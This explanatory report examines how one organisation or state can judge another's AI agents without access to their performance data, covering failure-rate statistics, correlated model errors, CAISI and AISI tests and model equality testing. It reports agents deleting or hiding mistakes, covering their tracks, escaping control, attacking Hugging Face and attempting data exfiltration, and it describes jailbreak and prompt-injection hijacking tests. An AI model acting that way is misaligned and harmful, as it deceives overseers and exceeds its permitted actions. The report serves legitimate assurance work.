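# Judging whether another organisation's or state's AI system is safe without seeing its performance data

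## What can an outsider not see, and why does it matter?

Companies, regulators and governments often have to judge whether an AI system is safe when someone else built and runs it. Many of these systems are now agents, which are programs built on a large AI model that carry out tasks, such as writing code or browsing websites, with little human direction. The organisation or state making the judgement is the assessing party, and the one that built or runs the system is the operating party. The operating party holds the performance data, which are records of what the system did in tests and in use, including its failures and near misses (events that could have become serious incidents but did not). An assessing party rarely has such records for any system except its own.

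Suppose developer A is considering letting developer B's agents work on A's code. A has full logs of its own agents, so it knows how many tasks they ran last month and can read the transcript of each one that went wrong. When A asks how safe B's agents are, B says only that they have had no serious incident. If A relies on them and they are unsafe, A's systems and customers bear the damage. If A refuses and they are safer than its own agents, it misses out on an improvement.

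### Turning B's answer into a safety claim

B's answer may well be true, but A cannot say what would make it false. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' public statements about the risk of losing control of their systems are likewise too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

For A's purposes, a safety claim is a statement that a named system, used in stated conditions, causes a specified harm no more often than a set limit. To test the claim, A needs the number of failures and the exposure, which is the amount of use, in runs, hours or miles, over which they were counted. A divides failures by exposure to get the failure rate, then compares it with the limit.

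Engineers in other fields already work in roughly this way. They write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope as one of the four components of a safety case, because an argument that holds in one setting may fail in another. In the procedure from *Safety Cases* (2024), the developer first states what it proposes to deploy, including supporting infrastructure, and where. It then breaks down the vague promise that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific ones, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will not leave the server.

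B's answer, treated the same way, comes out as follows. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Part of the claim | What B supplied | What a testable version would name |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our agents" | Agent version 4.2, with the safeguards it ships with |
| Conditions of use | Nothing | Editing code in a customer's repository, with no access to the open internet |
| Harm | "Serious incident", undefined | Deleting data, or sending it out, without authorisation |
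| Exposure | Nothing | 3 million runs between March and August |
| Limit | Nothing | At most one such event per 100,000 runs |

B decides what counts as "serious", even though the word looks like the most solid thing B has offered. In 2026, researchers documented that agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had taken over a German-language coding wiki and had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to it. OpenAI had known of the episode and had not disclosed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the company's statement, in which OpenAI explained that it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) that it had already shared. OpenAI also held that the activity was not a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges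 remain*. A developer that classifies events this way could honestly report a spring without security incidents. OpenAI conceded that the field had no clear standard for reporting such events, and on 16 September it published its own, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

B may have no numerical risk limit to share, even if it wants to help. Developers' published safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). B could offer a comparison instead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for claims that a system is at least as safe as its previous version or some other comparator, for use when nobody can quantify absolute safety. This helps A only if it knows how the comparator has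 performed. If the comparator is B's own previous version, A can't see that performance data either.

### Four things A cannot see

If B fills in the whole table, A has a claim that could be false, but only B's word that it is true. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) calls a claim like this "fragile" when, among other things, no independent party can reproducibly check it under comparable conditions. A cannot see how many failures B's agents had or over how much use, whether the version B describes is the one in use, or how hard B looked for failures.

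A count of failures doesn't show how often a system fails unless the number of runs is also known. In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations. Even if the figure is accurate, the complaint doesn't give the number of test runs. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 8 in 1,000 over ten thousand runs, but less than one in a million over a hundred million. The six incident reports that OpenAI released with its September framework also lack this number. CNA reported OpenAI's warning that they describe individual instances and are not evidence of how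 often misalignment occurs.

A company can draw on usage data that outsiders lack. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes estimating how often its models misbehave in real use from at least some 200,000 conversations per model, across 19 categories of undesirable behaviour. This gives the company both a count of failures and the number of conversations examined, though the count leaves out any failure that fits none of the categories.

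The number of failures B records depends as much on how closely it monitors its agents as on how many times it runs them. If *r* is the true failure rate per run, *n* the number of runs, and *d* the share of failures that B's monitoring catches, B will record *r* × *n* × *d* failures on average. Suppose the agents fail once in 1,000 runs, B has run them 2,000 times, and its monitoring catches one failure in ten. B should expect two real failures and 0.2 recorded ones. If failures occur independently, the chance that B's log is empty is about 82% (*e* to the power −0.2). B would then honestly report no serious incident, even though its agents had probably already failed at least once.

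Now suppose B runs the same agents 20,000 times and catches nine failures in ten. It should expect 18 entries in the log, and the chance that the log is empty falls to about 1 in 66 million. B's sentence is therefore close to worthless in the first case and very strong evidence in the second. A cannot tell which case applies because it knows neither *n* nor *d*.

*d* also varies with the kind of failure, because an agent that wipes a database gets noticed but one that covers its tracks may not. The cases OpenAI disclosed in September included models that hid mistakes from users. B may not know its own *d* well either, since developers have missed failures of their own agents until outsiders pointed them out.

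All of this arithmetic concerns one system, and A does not know whether that is the system B is offering. B may have gathered its record on last year's model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes tying any finding to a specific version, with its components, permitted uses and operating environment, and reopening it whenever the developer ships an update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an initially accurate audit conclusion may mislead within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users' habits all change.

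Versions of a model can also differ in their safeguards. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI builds protections into the models it releases but omits or removes them from models it is training or experimenting with. If that is right, an outsider can learn nothing about the unprotected models inside the company from the public product's clean record.

### Data that B withholds and data that nobody collected

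When an outsider finds a gap in what another organisation or state tells it about an AI system, the other party may be withholding records, or the records may not exist. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to know where each type of record would come from.

Kalkar and colleagues divide the evidence into upstream and downstream information. The developer holds the upstream information, which covers how the system was made and includes training data, design methods, test protocols, version records and pre-release error data. Downstream information comes from the system's deployment and use, and includes operational logs, complaints, incident records and evidence of how human overseers dealt with the system. Developers have been known to limit access to upstream information. Kalkar and colleagues write that downstream information often isn't collected at all, even when a developer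 deploys its own system. B, which builds and runs its agents, could therefore be sincere when it says it has no log of near misses.

The loss is serious because the model and its training data, the usual focus of debates about access, are not enough to establish how a system behaves once people use it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of what litigants can obtain from AI companies, treats logs and other traces from after deployment as the primary source on that question. A can obtain existing logs through a contract, a court order or an inspector. If B kept no logs, A can only get B to start recording and then wait for enough use to build up.

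### Who is asking

A is a rival developer. Few people are better than rival developers at interpreting evidence about AI agents, but little of it reaches them. Cotra reports that sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is very hard, socially and legally, so researchers at AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. These include system cards, the reports that often come out with new models, which can give little detail about how the developer reached its test results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A can try out whatever B sells to the public, offer to swap records, or turn B's agents away, but it cannot compel B to hand over anything.

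A customer has a contract and the logs of its own use, which provide downstream information about a small part of the system's work. A large customer can bargain for more. Customers seldom get upstream information, although the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to share some of it with companies that build on them. Some customers cannot even produce records of the system they run. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which depended on an outside developer to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to supply credible, complete data on time, which hampered the audits.

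Regulators have legal powers, which on paper are the strongest means of getting information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both provide for confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks that large developers see in their internal use of models. But the developer writes the summary, and a regulator must know what to ask for before it can demand the underlying material. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this problem in one US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights "on request", but a system that a company uses only internally produces none of the public signals that would prompt a request.

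Outsiders who know what to ask for may still not get it. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details about the full set of incidents. OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) called the company's efforts "extensive and transparent" and pointed to a technical report and a separate independent one that it had published.

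A rival state cannot use a contract or a subpoena to obtain performance data. It can test whatever the other side releases, as a foreign company can. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. A rival state can also use its intelligence services, or offer access to its own systems in exchange for access to the other side's. But the systems that worry it most may be ones that the other state never releases, which it cannot test.

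### Why B may keep quiet

B may have good reasons for saying so little. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that details of how a developer uses its models internally could expose proprietary workflows to competitors. A is a competitor. The same details could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around the safeguards. Some test material is itself dangerous, because a thorough set of questions about whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon is partly a guide to building one. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, and add that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them. But they also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work.

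The same reasons for withholding data can also be used to hide a bad record. A log of every way B's agents have failed is sensitive because it would show attackers their weaknesses, but it is also the document that would embarrass B most. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms from Apollo that are meant to separate the motives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. These terms offer real protection, but a reader of the published report still has to trust that a redacted passage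 was a trade secret.

A can infer rather little from a developer's silence. If secrecy had no honest use, every developer with a clean record would publish it, and A could treat silence as a bad sign. But secrecy does have honest uses, so developers with good records and developers with bad ones both keep quiet. Silence is certainly no sign of a clean record. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI firms have often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

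A can conclude that there is too little evidence to call B's agents either safe or unsafe. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this conclusion, if well supported, should be a valid result of an evaluation, so that a company gains nothing by withholding what the evaluator needs. It is the only conclusion A could defend here, because B has supplied just one sentence.

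## How much does a party's own record say about someone else's system?

A has its own agents' record. If the two companies' agents are much alike, A could use its own failure rate as a first estimate of B's. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how precisely A knows its own rate and how much developers differ.

### What A knows about its own agents

Suppose A's agents had 4 serious failures in 200,000 runs, or 2 in 100,000. With different luck, the count could easily have been 2 or 8. A can calculate an exact 95% interval for its true rate using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, which gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a constant average rate. The upper end, about 5.1 in 100,000, is the rate at which A would have had only a 2.5% chance of seeing 4 failures or fewer. The lower end, about 0.5 in 100,000, is the rate at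 which it would have had only a 2.5% chance of seeing 4 or more. Even for A's own agents, the highest plausible rate is more than nine times the lowest.

This interval is right only if the runs are independent, conditions stay the same and A notices every failure. Agents can easily break the first assumption. If one bad software update caused all 4 failures, A has seen only one event. If such events always cause 4 failures each, the interval widens to between 0.05 and 11 in 100,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for dependent runs by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed.

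As for stable conditions, Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A's figure likewise describes A's agents doing the work A gives them. If A's monitoring catches only half of the agents' failures, both ends of the interval double, to about 1.1 and 10.2 in 100,000.

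A count of failures also doesn't show their type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a safety monitor in a self-driving car that made 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed hazards. An assessor who knows only that there were four failures can't rule out that all four were missed hazards. They show that such coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. A can use its transcripts to sort its own four failures by type, but it can't do this for B's failures.

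### From A's rate to B's

To carry its estimate over to B, A needs some model of how developers differ. A simple one treats each developer's true failure rate, *λ*, as a draw from a common distribution:

log *λ* = *μ* + *σz*

Here *μ* is the centre of the distribution, *σ* is the standard deviation of the log rates, and *z* is drawn separately for each developer from a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If *σ* is zero, all developers have the same rate, and A's record is as informative about B as about A. If *σ* is 1, 95% of developers have rates between about one-seventh of the central rate and seven times it (*e*^1.96 ≈ 7.1).

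But A doesn't know where the centre is. Its own agents may be unusually safe or unusually bad, and B's may lie on the opposite side of the centre. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*, so with *σ* at 1, B's rate may be up to 16 times higher or lower than A's. Once A adds the uncertainty about its own rate, the factor rises to about 19, so B's true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 38 in 100,000.

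The table repeats the calculation for other values of *σ*, assuming A knows nothing else about the centre. It uses a normal approximation for the log of A's own rate, so its first row differs slightly from the exact interval.

| Assumed *σ* | 95% range for B's rate, per 100,000 runs | Chance that B's rate is above 5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 5.3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 11 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.1 to 38 | 27% |
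| 2 | 0.007 to 560 | 37% |

Which row applies matters a great deal, but A cannot tell from its own record. That record is a single draw from the distribution, which is compatible with any value of *σ*, just as measuring one person's height very carefully doesn't show how much heights vary. More data of the same kind hardly helps. With 4,000 failures in 200 million runs, A would know its own rate to within about 3%, but if *σ* is 1, the factor for B would fall only from 19 to 16.

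The spread among A's own models may be far smaller than the spread between companies, because A built all of them with much the same staff, data and test procedures. To estimate *σ* properly, A would need failure rates from several developers, all counted in the same way. Even if A knew five developers' rates exactly, the 95% interval for *σ* would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which is wide enough to span several rows of the table.

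Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with conventional software. An engineer can treat a new product as one of a population of similar products, but may go wrong because the sample of earlier products is too small or because the new product does not belong to that population. Checking whether it belongs would require a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no such measure existed. US analysts had made a comparable mistake when they misjudged the size of Soviet nuclear tests by reading the seismic signals as if they came from American ground.

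Even if A sets this worry aside, one success is weak evidence. Suppose *n* earlier products all met their safety requirement, and the assessor began with no opinion about how often such products do. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next one will meet it as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If A counts its own agents as the one earlier success, it gets a probability of two thirds for B. It would need 18 successes and no failures to reach 95%. Littlewood and Strigini thought the assumptions behind this formula were probably optimistic.

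### Testing B's agents directly

A doesn't have to guess *σ* if it can observe enough runs of B's own agents. Suppose A will accept any failure rate below 5 in 100,000. If B's true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* runs with no failures, A can therefore be 95% confident that B's rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the "rule of three". To be that confident that B's rate is below its limit, A needs to observe about 60,000 runs without a failure.

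If one run fails, A needs about 95,000 runs in total to support the same claim. Even if B's agents are as safe as A estimates its own to be, with 2 failures per 100,000 runs, they have only a 30% chance of completing 60,000 runs without a failure.

A may want to count part of its own 200,000 runs towards the total. One way is to use a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power *w* between 0 and 1. With Poisson data, this means multiplying both the failures and the runs by *w*. If *w* is one quarter, A's record counts as 1 failure in 50,000 runs. The next table shows how many failure-free runs A would then need from B, assuming A treats all failure rates as equally likely before using either record.

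| Weight on A's record | What A's record counts as | Failure-free runs of B's agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 failures in 200,000 runs | None |
| 1/2 | 2 failures in 100,000 runs | 26,000 |
| 1/4 | 1 failure in 50,000 runs | 45,000 |
| 0 | Nothing | 60,000 |

B, or a regulator, can see the weight and argue about it, which is an advantage of this method. But A has no more basis for choosing *w* than it had for choosing *σ*, because both express how alike the two developers are. At full weight, A would approve B's agents without watching a single run, and could not tell from its own data that this was a mistake. Discounting also makes the borrowed rate less certain without changing it. At a weight of one quarter, the rate from A's record is still 2 in 100,000, which will bias A's estimate downward if B's agents are much worse.

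### When failures must be very rare

A limit of 5 in 100,000 is lenient for some harms. To show that B's agents cause a catastrophe less than once in 100 million runs, A would need 300 million runs without one. A developer with a popular product might accumulate that many in ordinary use, but an outsider testing it could not.

Aviation engineers faced this problem with flight software decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one fail.

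Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and do so independently, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But it is hard to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. The true rate of joint failure would be about a thousand times the rate they had calculated by assuming independence.

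Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit using Bayesian methods, which start with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and update it with data. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without failure should put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours at 50%. To put the chance of a failure in the next billion hours that low, the assessor must observe a billion failure-free hours or start out almost convinced that the system is that reliable.

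Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same argument to self-driving cars, with human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the US. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

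Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, tried to reduce that figure with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and with no failures to learn from, the result depends heavily on which prior they pick. The method requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a stated engineering goal. The assessor then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the safety claim the least support. When testing produces no failures, the resulting confidence is:

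*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Here *ε* is the failure rate set as the engineering goal, *θ* is the assessor's initial confidence that the car meets it, *p* is the limit to be shown and *n* is the number of failure-free miles. For a goal 100 times safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues calculate that *n* must be 69 million if *θ* is 90%, but 476 million if *θ* is 10%. The same formula applied to A's limit, with a goal 100 times stricter, gives about 15,000 failure-free runs if *θ* is 90% and 104,000 if it is 10%. So high initial confidence can cut the testing to a quarter of what the rule of three requires, while low confidence raises it above that amount.

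Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on simulation, verification of the simpler safety subsystems, and the history of similar systems that passed similar checks. B may have the first two kinds of evidence, but A has seen neither. To use the third, A would again have to judge how similar B's agents are to any system it knows.

They also calculated how much road testing a new version of a car needs when its developer relies on the old version's record of 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no road testing. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor began 90% confident that the old version met its engineering goal but believes only that the new one is probably no worse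 than the old.

This is close to A's problem, except that one manufacturer built both versions, whereas A is comparing two companies. If A has no reason to think B's agents safer or less safe than its own, its confidence that B's are no worse is one half. The formula then gives about 300 million miles, more than the 275 million for a car with no history. Past a certain point, more failure-free miles by the old version increase the testing the new one needs, because on the most pessimistic prior a spotless record becomes evidence that the old version was exceptionally safe, rather than that both are safe.

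Some of the objections have weakened since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on their paper and accept that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible. It is then less certain whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks each run as a success or failure can be trusted. They also explain that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence someone can collect about it, although some readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. Salako and Muhammad describe later work on staged deployment, in which safe operation on a small scale supports a claim about the next, somewhat larger stage. A could bring in B's agents this way, starting with work where a failure would do little harm.

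### Do similar systems fail alike?

A has an argument for a small *σ*. A and B probably trained their models on much of the same text, with similar architectures and methods, so one might expect the models to fail in similar ways.

Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this should happen even when the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the next program is more likely to fail on it too. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and, according to *Builder,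 Defender, Breaker* (2026), again found many shared failures.

The largest body of evidence on language models concerns multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Having the same developer increased agreement by only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, so most of the overlap doesn't depend on a shared developer, as A would hope.

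Two papers from 2026 find the same pattern in other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

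Some failures are common to nearly every model, and comparing models in pairs understates how often this happens. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

It is less clear whether the overlap grows as models improve. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how often programs written by different models fail on the same inputs. A score of 0 means the overlap expected by chance. The most similar pair, two weaker models, scored 2.40, and the least similar pair scored 0.80. Stronger models had more distinctive failures, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. Writing code is closer to what A's and B's agents do than answering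 multiple-choice questions, so A shouldn't assume that better agents' failures will overlap more.

None of these results shows how often B's agents fail. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong, so that accuracy doesn't distort the comparison. Suppose A's agents fail on 20 of 1,000 tasks, and B's fail on the same 20 in the same way, plus another 180. The two agree perfectly by that measure, even though B's agents fail ten times as often.

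The missing piece can be written down exactly. Imagine that both companies' agents attempt the same tasks. The number of tasks on which both fail is the same whichever company one starts from, so:

B's rate = A's rate × (share of A's failures that B's agents repeat) / (share of B's failures that A's agents repeat)

If A can get access to B's agents, it can give them the tasks its own agents failed and estimate the share that B's agents also fail. For example, B's agents might fail three of the four. If A's agents would also fail every task that B's agents fail, B's failure rate is 1.5 in 100,000. If they would fail only a tenth of those tasks, B's rate is 15 in 100,000. To find out which is right, A needs a list of B's failures, which is in the performance data B has not shared.

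The studies also measure wrong answers and faulty code, whereas A worries about agents that delete data or send it out without authorisation. How often agents do this depends partly on the permissions, safeguards and monitoring that B puts around its model. Two companies with nearly identical models could still differ widely in all three.

A can reasonably use this work to guess where B's agents will fail. A's own four failures and its near misses are good candidates for the first tests to run on them. But the same overlap makes A's model a poor judge of the results. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the errors they shared as correct. A model's confidence doesn't guard against this either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that, in a small sample of 46 difficult science questions,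 GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they had in common. If A uses its own model to check the work of B's agents, the model is most likely to miss the mistakes that A's own agents would have made.

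## What can outside tests and joint tests show?

Besides reasoning from its own record, A can run its own tests without B's agreement if B sells access to its agents or publishes its model's weights. But A chooses the tasks and builds the test environment, so the rate it measures applies to that test and may be far from the rate in actual use.

### Tests that need no permission

Some of the most detailed published tests of this kind come from governments examining foreign models. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the American models did better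 on nearly all the benchmarks, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its staff ran the published weights on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked their set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores, as CAISI (2026) explains. They also fixed the list of benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick them by result. To combine the scores they adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model completes the task is:

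P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. DeepSeek V4 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked level with models only two months older.

The individual scores may help explain the difference. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6, from the American developer Anthropic, scored 91%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. These scores are consistent with DeepSeek having reported the benchmarks that favoured its model, but also with the model having been trained on public test questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale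 AI, which builds tests with CAISI, says governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The article also reports that CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

A model's ability limits the harm it could do, but A mainly wants to know how often B's agents misbehave. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. Whether the model looked safe would therefore have depended on which of these tests an assessor ran.

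CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working with. None of 31 public attacks succeeded, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a hijacking rate of zero. CAISI then used an automated system that kept adapting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) but fewer than the closed American models.

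In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, limited to hacking ability. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, at levels from technical non-expert to expert. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, with ten runs per model. A full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The next table shows the results beside CAISI's, expressed as the age of the closed model that each open model matched.

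| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose, as CAISI reads them | About 2 months behind | – |
| CAISI, all subjects | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking only | – | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them than simulated networks. When a model stalls partway through a network, AISI can't tell from the record whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over a long task. The networks also have no active defenders. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance, and it warns against drawing conclusions about anything except hacking.

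### What an outsider's test leaves out

A developer that runs its own service can add filters, monitor use and ban abusive users. A tester who downloads the weights doesn't test these protections, so the results can make the service look less safe than it is. CAISI did not query Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and cautions that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards. The same tests can understate the risk from people who download the model, who can remove its trained refusals. CAISI therefore treats its findings as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

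A tester therefore has to decide which system the claim is about. CAISI tested leading American models with their outer safeguards off to measure their full ability, and with them on to learn what the public could extract. Ordinary customers get only the version with safeguards. That version suits A, which would be using B's agents with those safeguards in place. But if A tests through B's service, B receives all the questions and could train its next model on them. A later section discusses secure enclaves, which might keep such questions secret.

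Small choices in the set-up also change the score. CAISI's staff used a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. They ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. The language of the test matters too. When CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic, so an English-only test would have missed most of the censorship.

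Even with a perfect copy of B's product, A cannot learn from testing it how other people use it. Suppose B's agents fail in 1% of long unattended jobs and 0.001% of short ones, and that one job in 1,000 is long. The failure rate in use is then about 2 in 100,000. If A tests equal numbers of long and short jobs, it will measure about 500 in 100,000, which is 250 times the rate in use. A can correct for this if it is only concerned with its own use, because it knows what mix of jobs it would give B's agents. A regulator concerned with all of B's customers would need B's usage records.

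Tests of a public product also cannot show how B's unreleased models behave, and some faults may appear only in circumstances that no tester thinks to try. In its findings on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same warning would apply to B's agents, since a test can count only the failures that its prompts bring out.

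### Is the service running the model it names?

A may also be testing the wrong model without knowing it. A company that hosts a model could swap in a cheaper or compressed version, or B could update its agents soon after A finishes testing, without telling A.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, many times each, and asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. The test needs a measure of similarity between two answers, *k*, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the service and *y* and *y′* are answers from the trusted copy, the distance between the two sources is:

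*D* = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

When the sources are identical, answers resemble each other as much across the two groups as within them, so *D* differs from zero only by chance. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and *k* is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 70% of the time and the service 50%, the average *k* is 0.58 within the trusted copy's answers, 0.5 within the service's and 0.5 across the two groups, so *D* is 0.08. To see whether chance could explain a value that large, the tester pools the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates *D*. Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024, and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

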